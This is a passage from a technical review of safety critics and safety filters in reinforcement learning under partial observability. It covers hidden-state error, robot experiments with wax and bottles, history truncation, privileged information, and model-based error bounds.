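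A negative $\hat b$ means that the critic understates the cost. A squared error would not show this, because it discards the sign. If the agent has memory, the test must restore it along with the simulator's state.

The measured cost must be defined the same way as the critic's estimate, with the same discount and the same rule for whether repeated violations count. It must also be measured over a long enough run. For a steady cost of 0.025 per step and $\gamma=0.99$, a critic that includes costs beyond the end of the episode correctly estimates 2.5. A test that starts ten steps before the end measures only 0.24, so the critic wrongly appears to overstate the risk about tenfold.

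Engineers should run the test once with random actions and once with the policy's preferred actions. In the two-action example, the average error is 0 for random actions and $-0.25$ for the lower-rated ones, and the difference is the selection bias. If both results are equally negative, the critic is more likely to be undertrained or out of date, and adding caution only for the preferred actions would not address the cause.

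For a safety filter, the most relevant actions are those it accepts. Suppose a filter accepts 900 test actions for which its critic estimates an average failure probability of 5%, and 72 of the runs end in failure. The measured failure rate is 8%, with a standard error of 0.9 percentage points, so the critic understates the risk of the accepted actions, even if its average error over all actions is zero.

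## Whether the observations are enough to predict the cost

A critic's risk estimates can be wrong even if its training is unbiased. If two situations produce the same observations but differ in risk, the critic must give both the same estimate, and making it more cautious raises both estimates equally.

### The part of the error that training cannot remove

Let $\rho(s)$ be the true risk of an action in state $s$, and let $f(o)$ be the critic's estimate, where $o$ stands for everything the critic receives. Write $\bar\rho(o)=\mathbb{E}[\rho(s)\mid o]$ for the average risk over the states that produce $o$, weighted by how often they occur. Adding and subtracting $\bar\rho(o)$ inside the squared error gives

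$$(f-\rho)^2=(f-\bar\rho)^2+2(f-\bar\rho)(\bar\rho-\rho)+(\bar\rho-\rho)^2 .$$

For a given $o$, the factor $f-\bar\rho$ is constant and $\bar\rho-\rho$ averages zero, so the middle term vanishes on average. This leaves

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(o)-\rho(s))^2\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[(f(o)-\bar\rho(o))^2\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(\rho(s)\mid o)\big].$$

Training can bring the first term on the right close to zero. The second term, the variance of the true risk given the observation, does not depend on $f$, so more data, a larger network or a different loss cannot reduce it, but a more informative input can.

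Suppose a robot holds an opaque bottle that is equally likely to be full or empty. If the robot tilts it, a full bottle spills with probability 0.9 and an empty one never does. The camera image is the same in both cases, so the best estimate of the spill probability is 0.45. This differs from the true probability by 0.45 in either case, and no estimate based on the image can reduce the mean squared error below 0.2025. A filter with a threshold of 0.5 permits every tilt, and nine out of ten full bottles spill. A threshold of 0.4 forbids every tilt, including the harmless ones. A calibration test would not reveal this problem, because 45% of all tilts end in a spill and the estimate is therefore perfectly calibrated.

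Adding a sensor that correctly reports whether the bottle is full 90% of the time changes the best estimates to 0.81 when it reports full and 0.09 when it reports empty. The irreducible error falls to 0.073. With the threshold at 0.5, the filter now stops 90% of tilts with a full bottle and permits 90% of those with an empty one.

Engineers with a simulator can estimate how much prediction error comes from not observing the hidden state by training one critic on the full state and another on the observations, then testing both on the same labels. In the bottle example, with one simulated tilt per label, the full-state critic has a squared error of 0.045 from chance alone, and the observation critic has 0.2475, a difference of 0.2025. On a real problem, this difference also includes any difference in how well the two networks fit their data.

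Some remedies give the critic new information at run time, and others only make better use of what it already receives.

| Remedy | New information at run time? | Effect in the bottle example |
|---|---|---|
| Extra sensor | Yes | Estimates move towards 0.9 and 0 |
| Longer history | Only if earlier observations showed the contents | As with a sensor in that case, otherwise none |
| Extra signals during training | No | The critic may learn to use faint visual clues; without any, the best estimate stays at 0.45 |
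| Lower filter threshold | No | Fewer spills, but the robot cannot tilt empty bottles either |
| Correction of data from an operator who knew the contents | No | Restores 0.45 where the data wrongly suggest 0 |

### Estimation gaps and prediction gaps

Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy tested this problem on a real robot arm in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, first released in October 2025. They distinguish an estimation gap, where the observations do not determine whether the robot is violating the constraint now, from a prediction gap, where the observations show a failure once it has happened but are not enough to predict it reliably. The bottle is an example of a prediction gap, since a spill is easy to see but the contents are not.

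To test the estimation gap, Kim and colleagues had a robot arm hold a pan of wax over a hotplate and keep the wax below 72°C. A colour camera shows melting but not temperature, while an infrared camera measures temperature directly. They recorded 180 runs in which a human operator raised and lowered the pan, and took the safety labels from the infrared images. They trained two latent safety filters, one with colour images only and one with both cameras. The robot's ordinary controller left the pan on the hotplate, so the filter had to lift it in time. The filter with both cameras did so in all 20 trials, while the colour-only filter failed in 17 of 20.

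In the prediction-gap experiment, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or filled with rice. The training data contained 650 runs, half of them with an empty bottle, and a run counted as a failure if more than five grains visibly spilled. One model received only colour images, while the other also received images from a touch sensor in the gripper's finger, which presumably registers the weight of the rice. Before each movement, each model predicted the outcome of the next 16 actions and output the highest spill probability among them.

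In 50 trials with a full bottle and no filter, the colour-only model predicted a spill probability below 0.2 for more than half of the action sequences that caused a spill. The model with touch did so only once. Hidden contents alone probably do not explain estimates this low, because with half the training bottles empty, a well-trained critic should predict about 0.5 for a tilt that would certainly empty a full bottle. The angle at which the rice starts to flow may also have been hard to predict, or the model may have fitted its data badly.

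### Measuring what the observations reveal

Kim and colleagues propose a test that engineers can run before they build a filter. It estimates the mutual information between an observation $X$ and the safety label $Y$, which is the amount by which the observation reduces uncertainty about the label:

$$I(Y;X)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid X)\ \ge\ H(Y)-L .$$

$H(Y)$ is the entropy of the label, which is 0 if all labels are the same and highest if half are unsafe. $L$ is the cross-entropy, on new data, of a simple linear classifier that predicts the label from the encoded observation. Dividing $H(Y) - L$ by $H(Y)$ gives a share between 0, if the observation doesn't help predict the label, and 1, if it determines the label.

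| Task and sensor | Share of information | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wax, colour | 0.221 | 0.870 | 0.626 |
| Wax, infrared | 0.801 | 0.969 | 0.983 |
| Wax, both | 0.853 | 0.979 | 0.988 |
| Rice, colour | 0.962 | 0.994 | 0.988 |
| Rice, touch | 0.221 | 0.838 | 0.687 |
| Rice, both | 0.968 | 0.995 | 0.988 |

Accuracy overstates how well the colour camera works for the wax, at 0.870 against 0.969 for infrared, because most images are safe. If 10% of images are unsafe, a classifier that always answers "safe" is right 90% of the time but provides no information. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on safe and on unsafe images, also shows the problem, since guessing scores 0.5 and the colour camera scores only 0.626.

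A low share does not prove that the information is missing, because a weak classifier also lowers the result. Cross-entropy, like squared error, splits into $H(Y\mid X)$ and a part that better training could remove. The test also uses only one observation at a time, whereas a filter with memory could partly infer the temperature from how long the pan has been on the hotplate. For the wax, Kim and colleagues used 40 runs and kept only a tenth of them for evaluation, so the exact values are uncertain.

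On the rice task, the colour camera scores 0.962 because the label describes the present and a spill that has already happened is visible, so this score doesn't measure prediction. To test prediction, Kim and colleagues gave each model three steps of history, let it predict 16 steps without further observations, and compared the predicted safety labels with the true ones. For the wax, the F1 score was 0.899 with colour alone and 0.986 with both cameras. The colour-only model's errors were mostly false alarms. In one example, it predicted that lifting the pan would overheat the wax.

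For the rice, the scores were almost identical, at 0.988 and 0.991, although the colour-only model was unreliable just before a spill. Most test sequences were probably easy because the bottle was upright or already pouring. Where the two models disagreed, the model with touch was right in 75% of cases. An average over all recorded states can therefore hide a difference in prediction quality that matters a great deal for a filter.

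A filter may learn to avoid visible damage rather than overheating, as a simulated version of the wax task shows. A vehicle heats up inside a hot zone and must leave before its heat passes a limit. In the colour images, an overheated vehicle looks burnt only after it has left the zone. The filter with infrared images accelerated the vehicle out of the zone, while the colour-only filter stopped it inside, where the damage stayed invisible. The training labels came from the true heat, so correct labels from a simulator do not prevent this error if the observations lack the information needed to predict them.

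### Two remedies without a new sensor

Kim and colleagues also tried to make the robot safer with only its colour camera. For the wax, they trained a model that receives colour images but must reconstruct both the colour and infrared images. The share of information in its encoded images was only 0.15, as expected, since the input had not changed. However, the F1 score of its predictions rose from 0.899 to 0.943, and its filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials.

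The model apparently learned from the infrared images that lifting the pan cools the wax, so the colour-only filter learned to lift the pan, but it still could not determine when. When it intervened, the wax's infrared brightness averaged 0.522 (standard deviation 0.208), on a scale where 0.75 corresponds to 72°C. The filter with both cameras intervened at an average of 0.695 (standard deviation 0.073). If brightness rises evenly over the camera's range of 57 to 77°C, these averages correspond to about 67°C and 71°C. The colour-only robot therefore avoids overheating by lifting the pan earlier than necessary, and at a much less consistent temperature.

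For the rice, they lowered the filter's threshold without changing the model, using a conformal correction like the one Feng and colleagues apply to reachability values. They collected 50 spills and set the threshold at the sixth-lowest spill probability the model had predicted for them. If new trials resemble the old ones, the filter accepts at most 12% of the action sequences that would cause a spill. The threshold was 0.02 for the colour-only model and 0.24 for the model with touch.

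With either filter, the robot then spilled in 7 of 50 trials with a full bottle (14%), close to the target. With an empty bottle, the filter with touch allowed the pouring motion in 60% of trials, but the colour-only filter allowed it in only 18%. The colour-only robot made the pouring motion about as rarely with empty bottles as with full ones, as the bottle example predicts for a critic that cannot tell them apart. Calibration made this robot safer but also prevented most of its useful work.

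### Longer histories

Past observations can give the critic information that the current observation lacks, without an extra sensor at run time. If the camera recorded someone filling the bottle earlier, a critic that retains this can estimate a cost of 0.9 instead of 0.45. A longer history never increases the irreducible error, since the critic can ignore observations that don't improve its estimate, but it makes the network harder to train.

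In November 2026, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-Time Convergence and Regret Guarantees for Neural Reinforcement Learning in POMDPs*, bounded the error that comes from cutting the history short. They assume that if two histories agree on their last $\ell$ steps, the resulting beliefs about the hidden state differ by at most $(1-\kappa)^\ell$, where $\kappa$ again measures how quickly old information stops mattering. For a critic with $w$ neurons per layer, $p$ input features and $K$ training steps, the mean squared error is then at most of the order of

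$$w^{-1/6}+w^{-4/p}+K^{-1/2}+(1-\kappa)^\ell ,$$

leaving out constants and logarithms. The first two terms come from the network and the third from limited training. The last comes from the truncated memory and shrinks exponentially. With $\kappa=0.5$, a window of 7 steps brings it below 0.01, and with $\kappa=0.1$, a window of 44 steps does. The result concerns reward critics, but for a fixed policy it applies equally to a bounded cost.

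The form of the bound is more useful than its numerical value, because bringing $w^{-1/6}$ down to 0.01 would take $10^{12}$ neurons per layer. In a small maze with 11 positions and 7 distinct observations, all the methods that Jingjuan Huang and colleagues tested did poorly with a window of one step. They improved with two steps, but four steps made little further difference.

The bound covers the error from using a short history instead of the full one, not the error from not knowing the true state. If no image ever reveals what is in the bottle, every history leads to the same belief, a 50% chance that the bottle is full. Truncating the history then adds no error, yet the critic's squared error is still 0.2025. If instead the camera once recorded the bottle being filled and the contents have not changed since, two histories can agree on any number of recent steps and still imply opposite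 contents. The assumption then fails, and a critic with a limited window loses the only observation that showed what was in the bottle.

Zaccaria and colleagues show how a designer can allow for the truncation error in a cost budget. If truncation changes the cost return by at most $\delta$, the designer lowers the budget by $\delta$ in the model that uses the short window. Every policy that meets the lower budget in that model also meets the original budget in the real environment. In the earlier example with $\delta=0.2$, a budget of 1 becomes 0.8. Their guarantee requires some policy with a true cost more than $2\delta$ below the original budget, which is below 0.6 in this example.

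The method stores a separate value for every possible window of recent observations and actions, so the table grows quickly as the window gets longer. The test environment is a seven-by-seven grid with five possible observations and four actions. A window with two past actions has 2,000 possible contents, and one with ten has about $5\times10^{13}$. Neural networks avoid such a table but lack the simple guarantee.

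A long window is not always necessary. Liu and colleagues found that their insulin controller performed about equally well with windows somewhat shorter or longer than its usual 24 minutes. Their error bound divides the information lost by the window by $(1-\beta)^2$ and the error of the risk predictor by $1-\beta$, where $\beta$ is the discount factor. At $\beta=0.9$, the bound multiplies lost information by 100 and prediction error by 10, so a better risk predictor may not compensate for a window that is too short.

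### Privileged information during training

A privileged critic is a common way to use a simulator's full state during training. It receives that state, while the policy receives only observations. The critic is not needed after training, so the real machine does not need the full state. But a safety filter needs its critic at run time, so it cannot use a privileged one directly.

*A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2025) explains why giving the critic the full state helps training. An ordinary critic's error bound includes a term for situations that its input fails to distinguish. This term disappears when the critic has the full state, although a different error remains in the policy update. In *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic*, Ebi, Ernst and colleagues (2025) prove that the critic can instead use any extra signal that depends on the state, and the estimated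 direction of policy improvement will still be correct on average. They propose two tests for choosing signals, one before training and one after. In their experiments, well-chosen signals matched or outperformed the full state.

In the bottle example, a privileged critic outputs 0.9 for the tilt when the bottle is full and 0 when it is empty. The policy cannot distinguish full bottles from empty ones, so over many training runs it responds to the average, 0.45. The privileged critic makes learning more accurate but gives the policy no information about whether the bottle is full.

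*PIGDreamer* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to safe reinforcement learning with camera images. It trains two latent dynamics models, one on the images and one on privileged simulator data such as hazard positions and the robot's velocity. Both models advance with the same actions during imagined trajectories. The policy receives only the image model's latent state, but the two critics and the predictors of reward and cost also use privileged information. Another loss term pulls the image model's latent state towards one computed from both the images and the privileged data. Only the image model and the policy run after training.

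Dongchi Huang and colleagues also present a theorem from which they conclude that agents without privileged information underestimate future costs. For a belief $b$ over states, the theorem amounts to

$$\sum_s b(s)\,\max_\pi V^\pi(s)\ \ge\ \max_\pi \sum_s b(s)\,V^\pi(s).$$

The left side of the inequality is the best value for an agent that knows the state, and the right side is the best value for one that does not. The inequality is correct for rewards, but the proof also takes the maximum for costs, as if the agent were trying to maximise them. For an agent that minimises cost, the proof should take the minimum, which reverses the inequality.

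Suppose a robot must tilt one of two bottles, and exactly one is full and certain to spill if tilted. The robot's expected cost is 0 if it knows which bottle is full and 0.5 if it doesn't. The best privileged value therefore understates the risk for a robot that doesn't know. For a fixed policy, the two sides of the theorem are equal. The critics in the experiments estimate the cost of the current policy, so more accurate training is a more likely explanation of the results than this theorem.

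The table compares ways to use privileged information. Its results are averages over three tasks with simulated walking robots. All the methods build on similar latent dynamics models and a Lagrangian penalty.

| Method | Use of privileged information | Reward | Cost | Extra training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDreamer | None | 4.52 | 4.24 | – |
| Distillation | The policy learns from a teacher that has the information | 1.08 | 11.87 | 43% |
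| Informed Dreamer | The latent state must reconstruct the information | 3.27 | 4.43 | 10% |
| Scaffolder | As above, plus privileged predictors, critics and exploration | 3.38 | 4.67 | 69% |
| PIGDreamer | Aligned latent states, privileged predictors and critics | 10.68 | 4.59 | 28% |

PIGDreamer earned 136% more reward than SafeDreamer, but its average cost was slightly higher. Most of the extra reward came from one task, in which a four-legged robot avoids hazards. The other three privileged methods did worse than SafeDreamer, which had no privileged information. The bottle example suggests why distillation did worst. A teacher that knows the contents tilts only the empty bottles, but a student that imitates it without knowing the contents tilts half of all bottles, including half of the full ones.

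The privileged critics contributed little by themselves. When Dongchi Huang and colleagues removed latent-state alignment but kept the privileged critics and predictors, the model performed only marginally better than one with no privileged information. Most of the benefit came from what the image model learned to extract from its images, much as in the wax experiment. *Reinformed Dreamer* (2026) notes that there is still no detailed theory of why privileged information helps such models.

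Privileged information did not help on PointButton1, a task in which a robot must press buttons among moving obstacles. PIGDreamer did no better than SafeDreamer, and even an agent that received the privileged data directly, both during and after training, did not earn more reward. So either the chosen signals lacked the information the agent needed, or something other than hidden state limited its performance. The published costs on this task also vary widely, averaging 12.5 in one comparison and 2.01 in another, against a limit of 2.

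### Hidden variables in recorded data

The best estimate for the bottle so far, 0.45, is correct on average. An estimate learned from recorded data can be wrong even on average if the person or policy that produced the data knew more than the critic does. *Safety Certificate against Latent Variables with Partially Unidentifiable Dynamics* (Jing and Nakahira, 2025) gives an example with a hidden variable that is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A certain action keeps the system safe with probability 1 in the first case and 0.1 in the second. The operator can observe the variable and takes the action only in the first case, so the action is always safe in the recordings. A controller that takes the action without observing the variable stays safe with probability $(1+0.1)/2=0.55$.

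A critic trained on these recordings would rate the action as risk-free, and more recordings of the same kind would not correct the error. Simulator data can have the same defect if a policy with access to the full state collects the data for a critic that receives only observations. Engineers can avoid this in a simulator by choosing some actions at random.

Jing and Nakahira propose a safety certificate, a condition that every action must meet, for this situation. Let $Q(x,t,u)$ be the probability that the system stays safe until the end of the episode if the controller takes action $u$ in the observed state $x$ at time $t$ and follows a reference policy $\pi$ afterwards. The controller may take $u$ only if

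$$Q(x,t,u)\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{u'\sim\pi}\big[Q(x,t,u')\big].$$

The action must be at least as safe as the reference policy's average choice. If $\pi$ picks evenly among three actions with safety probabilities of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, the controller may use the last two. At least one action always qualifies, because the safest one cannot be below the average. The expected probability of staying safe never falls from one step to the next. If it starts above $1-\epsilon$ under the reference policy, it stays at or above $1-\epsilon$ for the whole episode. Unlike the proof for SQRL, the proof of this guarantee does not assume that every safe state has an action leading to another safe state.

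The difficulty is to estimate $Q$ from biased recordings. One method uses a recorded intermediate variable $m$ that carries the whole effect of the action, such as brake pressure if the pedal affects the car only through it. The true effect of action $u$ is then

$$P(x'\mid x,u)=\sum_m P(m\mid x,u)\sum_{u'}P(x'\mid x,u',m)\,P(u'\mid x),$$

where the data supply every probability on the right. The formula combines the effect of the pedal on the pressure with the effect of the pressure on the car, averaged over the pedal positions that drivers actually chose. The hidden variable must not influence the pressure except through the pedal.

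In a simulation, a car had to obey a changing speed limit for ten steps on a road whose slipperiness it could not measure. The recorded drivers knew how slippery the road was and braked harder where necessary. The certificate kept the probability of staying safe above the required 80%, while a barrier-function controller based on the recorded statistics did not. However, Jing and Nakahira gave their controller an unbiased estimate of $Q$ from the start, so the simulation tests the certificate but not the method for correcting the data.

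The proof also assumes that, given the observed state, the hidden variable is independent of everything that happened before. This may be roughly true of changing patches of ice, but not of a bottle that stays full throughout the episode. Even where the assumption holds, the certificate only corrects the cost estimate, in this case from 1 to 0.55. The hidden variable remains unobserved, so the controller still cannot distinguish the safe cases from the dangerous ones.

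## Whether a learned dynamics model makes the critic more accurate

A latent dynamics model gives a safety critic memory and imagined trajectories to train on, but the model's errors can enter the critic's training targets. If the model predicts that a car will stop just before a wall when the car would actually hit it, the imagined data contain no crash and the critic learns that the approach is safe. Training on real transitions avoids this kind of error because they record what the car actually did.

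The risk depends on how a method uses its model. Safe SLAC uses the model only to produce the critic's input, while LAMBDA trains its critics on imagined trajectories.

### How transition errors add up

Suppose the policy is fixed, the cost is between 0 and $c_{\max}$, and for every state and action, the total variation distance between the model's next-state distribution $\hat P$ and the true distribution $P$ is at most $\delta$. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. If $\delta=0.01$ and the true chance of a skid is 5%, the model's estimate must be between 4% and 6%.

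Let $V$ be the true discounted cost return and $\hat V$ the cost return inside the model. Both satisfy a one-step equation with the same immediate cost:

$$V(s)=c(s)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{P}[V(s')],\qquad \hat V(s)=c(s)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat P}[\hat V(s')].$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first, then adding and subtracting $\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat P}[V(s')]$, gives

$$V(s)-\hat V(s)=\gamma\big(\mathbb{E}_{P}[V(s')]-\mathbb{E}_{\hat P}[V(s')]\big)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat P}\big[V(s')-\hat V(s')\big].$$

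$V$ lies between 0 and $c_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. Moving a share $\delta$ of the probability changes the average of such a quantity by at most $\delta$ times its range, so the first term is at most $\gamma\delta c_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. If $D$ is the largest error at any state, the second term is at most $\gamma D$. Therefore $D\le\gamma\delta c_{\max}/(1-\gamma)+\gamma D$, and

$$D\le\frac{\gamma\,\delta\,c_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

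Researchers call this the simulation lemma. As *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes, the bound grows with the square of the effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$. With $\delta=0.01$ and $c_{\max}=1$, it is 0.9 out of a possible 10 at $\gamma=0.9$, but 99 out of a possible 100 at $\gamma=0.99$, so it gives almost no information for long horizons. Errors in the predicted cost matter less in theory, since an error of at most 0.01 per step adds no more than 1 to the bound at $\gamma=0.99$.

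Some of the looseness comes from the proof. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that it charges the full $\delta$ again at every step, even for probability that the model has already misplaced. They track how much the two distributions still overlap, which is at least $(1-\delta)^t$ after $t$ steps. This gives the smallest possible bound:

$$D\le c_{\max}\left(\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\delta)}\right).$$

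For $\gamma=0.99$ and $\delta=0.01$, the bound is about 49.7 instead of 99. Lobel and Parr give a two-state example that reaches it. In terms of costs, a robot that is permanently stuck in a hazard zone and incurs a cost of 1 per step has a true cost return of 100. If the model gives the robot a 1% chance of escaping at each step, the cost return under the model is only 50.3. A critic trained in this model would understate the cost by about half, even though the model is almost right about each step.

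Since no analysis based on $\delta$ alone can improve the bound, *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) argues that improvements must come from how the model learns. Real models probably do much better than the worst case, because errors in different directions partly cancel. However, the bound requires $\delta$ to hold at every state and action, which recorded data cannot establish. The 2022 survey describes another version of the bound, with one term for the model's error and another for the difference between the new policy and the policy that collected the data.

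Shortening the imagined trajectories does not solve the problem by itself. A critic that bootstraps only on imagined steps converges to $\hat V$ whether each trajectory has one step or fifteen, because the value estimate at the end of each trajectory was also learned from imagined steps. Safe SLAC's critic learns from real transitions, so the bound does not apply to it.

### A bound for a single step

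Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, ask how much the safety margin can shrink in one step. Their agent adapts to a new task by using the history of its earlier episodes as input, while its network weights stay fixed. An encoder turns this history and the current state into a latent state $z_t$. Four critics then estimate the future cost of each candidate action, and the method uses the highest estimate, $Q^+$. If $B_t$ is what remains of the cost budget, the margins of an action and of a state are

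$$b_Q(z_t,B_t,a)=B_t-Q^+(z_t,a),\qquad b_V(z_t,B_t)=B_t-\min_{a'}Q^+(z_t,a').$$

Let $f(z_t,a_t)$ be the model's average prediction of the next latent state. The critic's one-step Bellman error is

$$\Delta_t=\max\Big\{0,\;c_t+\min_{a'}Q^+\big(f(z_t,a_t),a'\big)-Q^+(z_t,a_t)\Big\},$$

and the theorem states that

$$b_V(z_{t+1},B_{t+1})\;\ge\; b_Q(z_t,B_t,a_t)-\Delta_t-L\varepsilon .$$

It assumes that the predicted latent state is within $\varepsilon$ of the actual one at every step considered, and that the critic's estimate for any given action differs between two latent states by at most $L$ times the distance between them. The minimum is over a finite set of candidate actions. In the main experiments, this set contains every action if the actions are discrete, and eight samples from the policy otherwise.

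For example, suppose the remaining budget is 10 and the critic predicts a cost of 7, so the margin is 3. The step costs 1, and the lowest estimate at the predicted next state is 6.5, so $\Delta_t=0.5$. With $L=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.005$, the next margin is at least $3-0.5-0.05=2.45$.

Kwon and colleagues also add up these losses over an episode. If the first margin is not negative, the episode's total cost exceeds the budget by at most the sum, over all its steps, of $\Delta_t$, $L\varepsilon$ and the amount by which the chosen action's estimate exceeds the lowest one available. This sum grows in proportion to episode length. Over 200 steps, the 0.05 in the example adds up to 10, so long horizons are still a problem, though a smaller one than in the simulation lemma.

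The theorem does not show that a dynamics model makes the critic more accurate. The agent observes the next latent state, and replacing $f(z_t,a_t)$ with $z_{t+1}$ in $\Delta_t$ gives a similar bound without the term $L\varepsilon$. The critic's training targets also use the observed next state, and the agent does not use the model's predictions when it acts. The model contributes only by shaping the latent state during training.

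The shield lowers the probability of actions with a negative margin but does not forbid them. An action whose estimated cost exceeds the budget by 1 keeps 37% of its weight. Kwon and colleagues tested the shield on five simulated tasks and compared it with SCARED, the agent it builds on. In three navigation tasks, the agent could not observe the goal or the hazards and had to infer their positions from earlier rewards and costs. In the other two tasks, running robots had to adapt to target speeds that were not used in training.

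In a small grid world, the shield raised the average return from 0.62 to 0.90 and reduced the average cost from 1.66 to 0.87. In the other two navigation tasks, the shielded agent had a higher cost in the first episodes and a lower one afterwards. With a four-legged running robot, the return rose from 248 to 324 and the cost fell from 1.34 to 0.34. With HalfCheetah, a second running robot, the cost fell from 1.84 to 0.35, but the return also fell, from 253 to 154.

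Kwon and colleagues' measurements cast doubt on their suggestion that the shield was so cautious on HalfCheetah because the model's prediction error was largest there.

| Task | Error in predicted latent state | Resulting change in critic's estimate | Critic's Bellman error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world | 0.0025 | 0.360 | 67.2 |
| Point robot | 0.0077 | 0.085 | 0.248 |
| Car | 0.0091 | 0.097 | 0.104 |
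| HalfCheetah | 0.0460 | 0.043 | 0.386 |
| Four-legged robot | 0.0048 | 0.051 | 0.719 |

The model's prediction error was largest in HalfCheetah but changed the critic's estimate least there, although differences in cost scale make comparisons between tasks uncertain. A more direct explanation is that in about a fifth of HalfCheetah decisions, none of the sampled actions passed the shield's test. Within each task, the critic's Bellman error (measured with a discount) was larger than the effect of the model's error. A better model would therefore have tightened the bound only slightly in most tasks.

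There is some evidence that learning the dynamics model improved the critic's input. In the grid world, the return fell from 0.90 to 0.77 without dynamics learning, and the cost rose from 0.92 to 1.75. But the version without dynamics learning also lacked the related training objectives, so the benefit may not come from predicting the next latent state.

The memory also had limits. After training on histories of about ten episodes, the agent had a return of 0.53 and a cost of 4.66 in its fiftieth episode. Training on histories of about fifty episodes raised the return to 0.98 and lowered the cost to 0.62.

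### Safe SLAC and LAMBDA

LAMBDA trains its critics on imagined data and Safe SLAC does not, so comparing them gives some evidence about the value of that data. Hogewind and colleagues tested Safe SLAC on six Safety Gym tasks, with a budget of 25 and three training runs per task. They took LAMBDA's results from the paper by As and colleagues instead of rerunning it.

On two of the easier navigation tasks, PointGoal1 and CarGoal1, Safe SLAC earned more reward than LAMBDA and kept its cost within the budget. On DoggoGoal1, it earned far more reward but slightly exceeded the budget, so the rewards are not comparable.

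PointGoal2, which has more hazards, gives the clearest sign that imagined data reduce the amount of real experience needed. After a million steps, Safe SLAC's reward was slightly below LAMBDA's. Safe SLAC needed about 40% more steps to catch up, and then continued to improve. The published curves compare two million steps of Safe SLAC with one million of LAMBDA, which favours Safe SLAC, but LAMBDA's reward had already levelled off by one million steps, so longer training would probably not have changed the final ranking.

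Hogewind and colleagues attribute LAMBDA's lower final reward to its pessimistic cost estimates, which leave part of the cost budget unused. If they are right, we can conclude little about imagined data from this result, because a method could use imagined data without being pessimistic. LAMBDA also took about 30% more computing time. That may be worthwhile on a real robot, where each step takes time and can cause damage.

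Both methods failed on PointPush1, where the robot has to push a box to a goal. Their policies were safe but earned little reward, while older algorithms that used sensor readings instead of images earned much more. Hogewind and colleagues explain that the box blocks the camera while the robot pushes it, so the agent has to rely on its latent state. In this task, the learned latent state did not make up for the lack of sensor readings.

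### SPOWL and SafeDreamer

Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov (2025), in *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning*, present SPOWL, which combines a learned policy with planning. SPOWL plans three steps ahead with a latent dynamics model and adds the critics' estimates of reward and cost after those steps. It executes the planned action only if the reward critic and the cost critic both rate it at least as good as the policy's action. Otherwise it follows the policy.

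The table shows the average reward after five million steps, with the average cost in brackets. All agents received body-sensor and lidar readings instead of images. The last three columns show model-free methods with a cost limit of 25: PPO with a Lagrangian penalty, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), and CVPO, which also learns from older data.

| Task | SPOWL | SafeDreamer | PPO | CPO | CVPO |
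|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 26.9 (1.5) | 12.0 (10.3) | 14.5 (19.7) | 19.2 (31.0) | 15.3 (22.9) |
| PointGoal2 | 13.7 (4.8) | 5.2 (0) | 2.0 (33.7) | 3.2 (26.1) | 2.0 (22.6) |
| PointPush1 | 18.7 (1.8) | 12.5 (7.3) | 4.4 (24.2) | 2.4 (25.5) | 10.4 (25.8) |
| PointButton1 | 10.0 (5.4) | 0.1 (0.3) | 3.7 (33.6) | 1.3 (22.8) | 10.1 (53.6) |
| CarGoal1 | 31.3 (1.0) | 6.6 (0) | 18.4 (30.5) | 21.6 (25.6) | 20.2 (34.8) |
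| DoggoGoal1 | 19.0 (0.3) | 1.1 (0) | 0 (21.8) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |
| AntGoal1 | 38.9 (2.0) | 0.2 (0) | 5.1 (23.6) | 0 (0) | 4.3 (41.5) |

SPOWL, which uses a learned dynamics model, had the highest reward in six tasks and almost matched CVPO in the seventh, with a tenth of the constraint cost. But a dynamics model does not guarantee such results, since SafeDreamer also uses one and learned almost nothing on PointButton1 and AntGoal1, where some model-free methods made progress. Latyshev and colleagues write that model-free methods also learned DoggoGoal1, but their table lists a reward of 0 for all of them on that task.

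SafeDreamer may have performed poorly for reasons other than an inaccurate model. On AntGoal1, it could not start collecting data because it needs episodes longer than 16 steps, and the task can end sooner. It also aims for almost no cost, while the model-free methods were allowed 25. When Latyshev and colleagues lowered PPO's cost limit to 2, its reward on CarGoal1 fell from 18.4 to 3.5, below SafeDreamer's 6.6.

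The model-free methods in the table are also weak by the standards of 2026. UCP, the model-free method of Moghimi and Ávila Pires, earned 26.2 on CarGoal1 at a cost of only 1.5. This result comes from a separate experiment, but it suggests that much of SPOWL's lead on this task is due to weak competitors rather than its dynamics model.

Latyshev and colleagues also tested SPOWL with only its policy and with only its planner. Planning worked well on PointGoal1, where the dynamics are simple, and reduced costs during training when the robot had to push a box. The policy learned faster on DoggoGoal1, whose four-legged robot is harder to control. Every version kept the dynamics model, so these tests measure the value of planning, not the model's effect on the critic. The published training target for SPOWL's cost critic uses the observed immediate cost but the model's prediction of the next latent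 state, so model errors can affect the critic even when the agent does not plan.

SPOWL's model predicts latent states, rewards and costs but does not reconstruct the observations. In one test, adding reconstruction lowered the reward and did not improve safety.

### Closer tests with reward critics

The comparisons of Safe SLAC with LAMBDA and of SPOWL with SafeDreamer measure the reward and cost of whole systems. *Learning Reward–Cost Balance in Safe RL via Score-Based World Models* (2026) also summarises its results as strong returns and fewer safety violations. These results are indirect evidence of the critic's accuracy, because a good planner or a well-adjusted multiplier can compensate for poor estimates. Researchers studying reward critics have isolated the model's effect more carefully.

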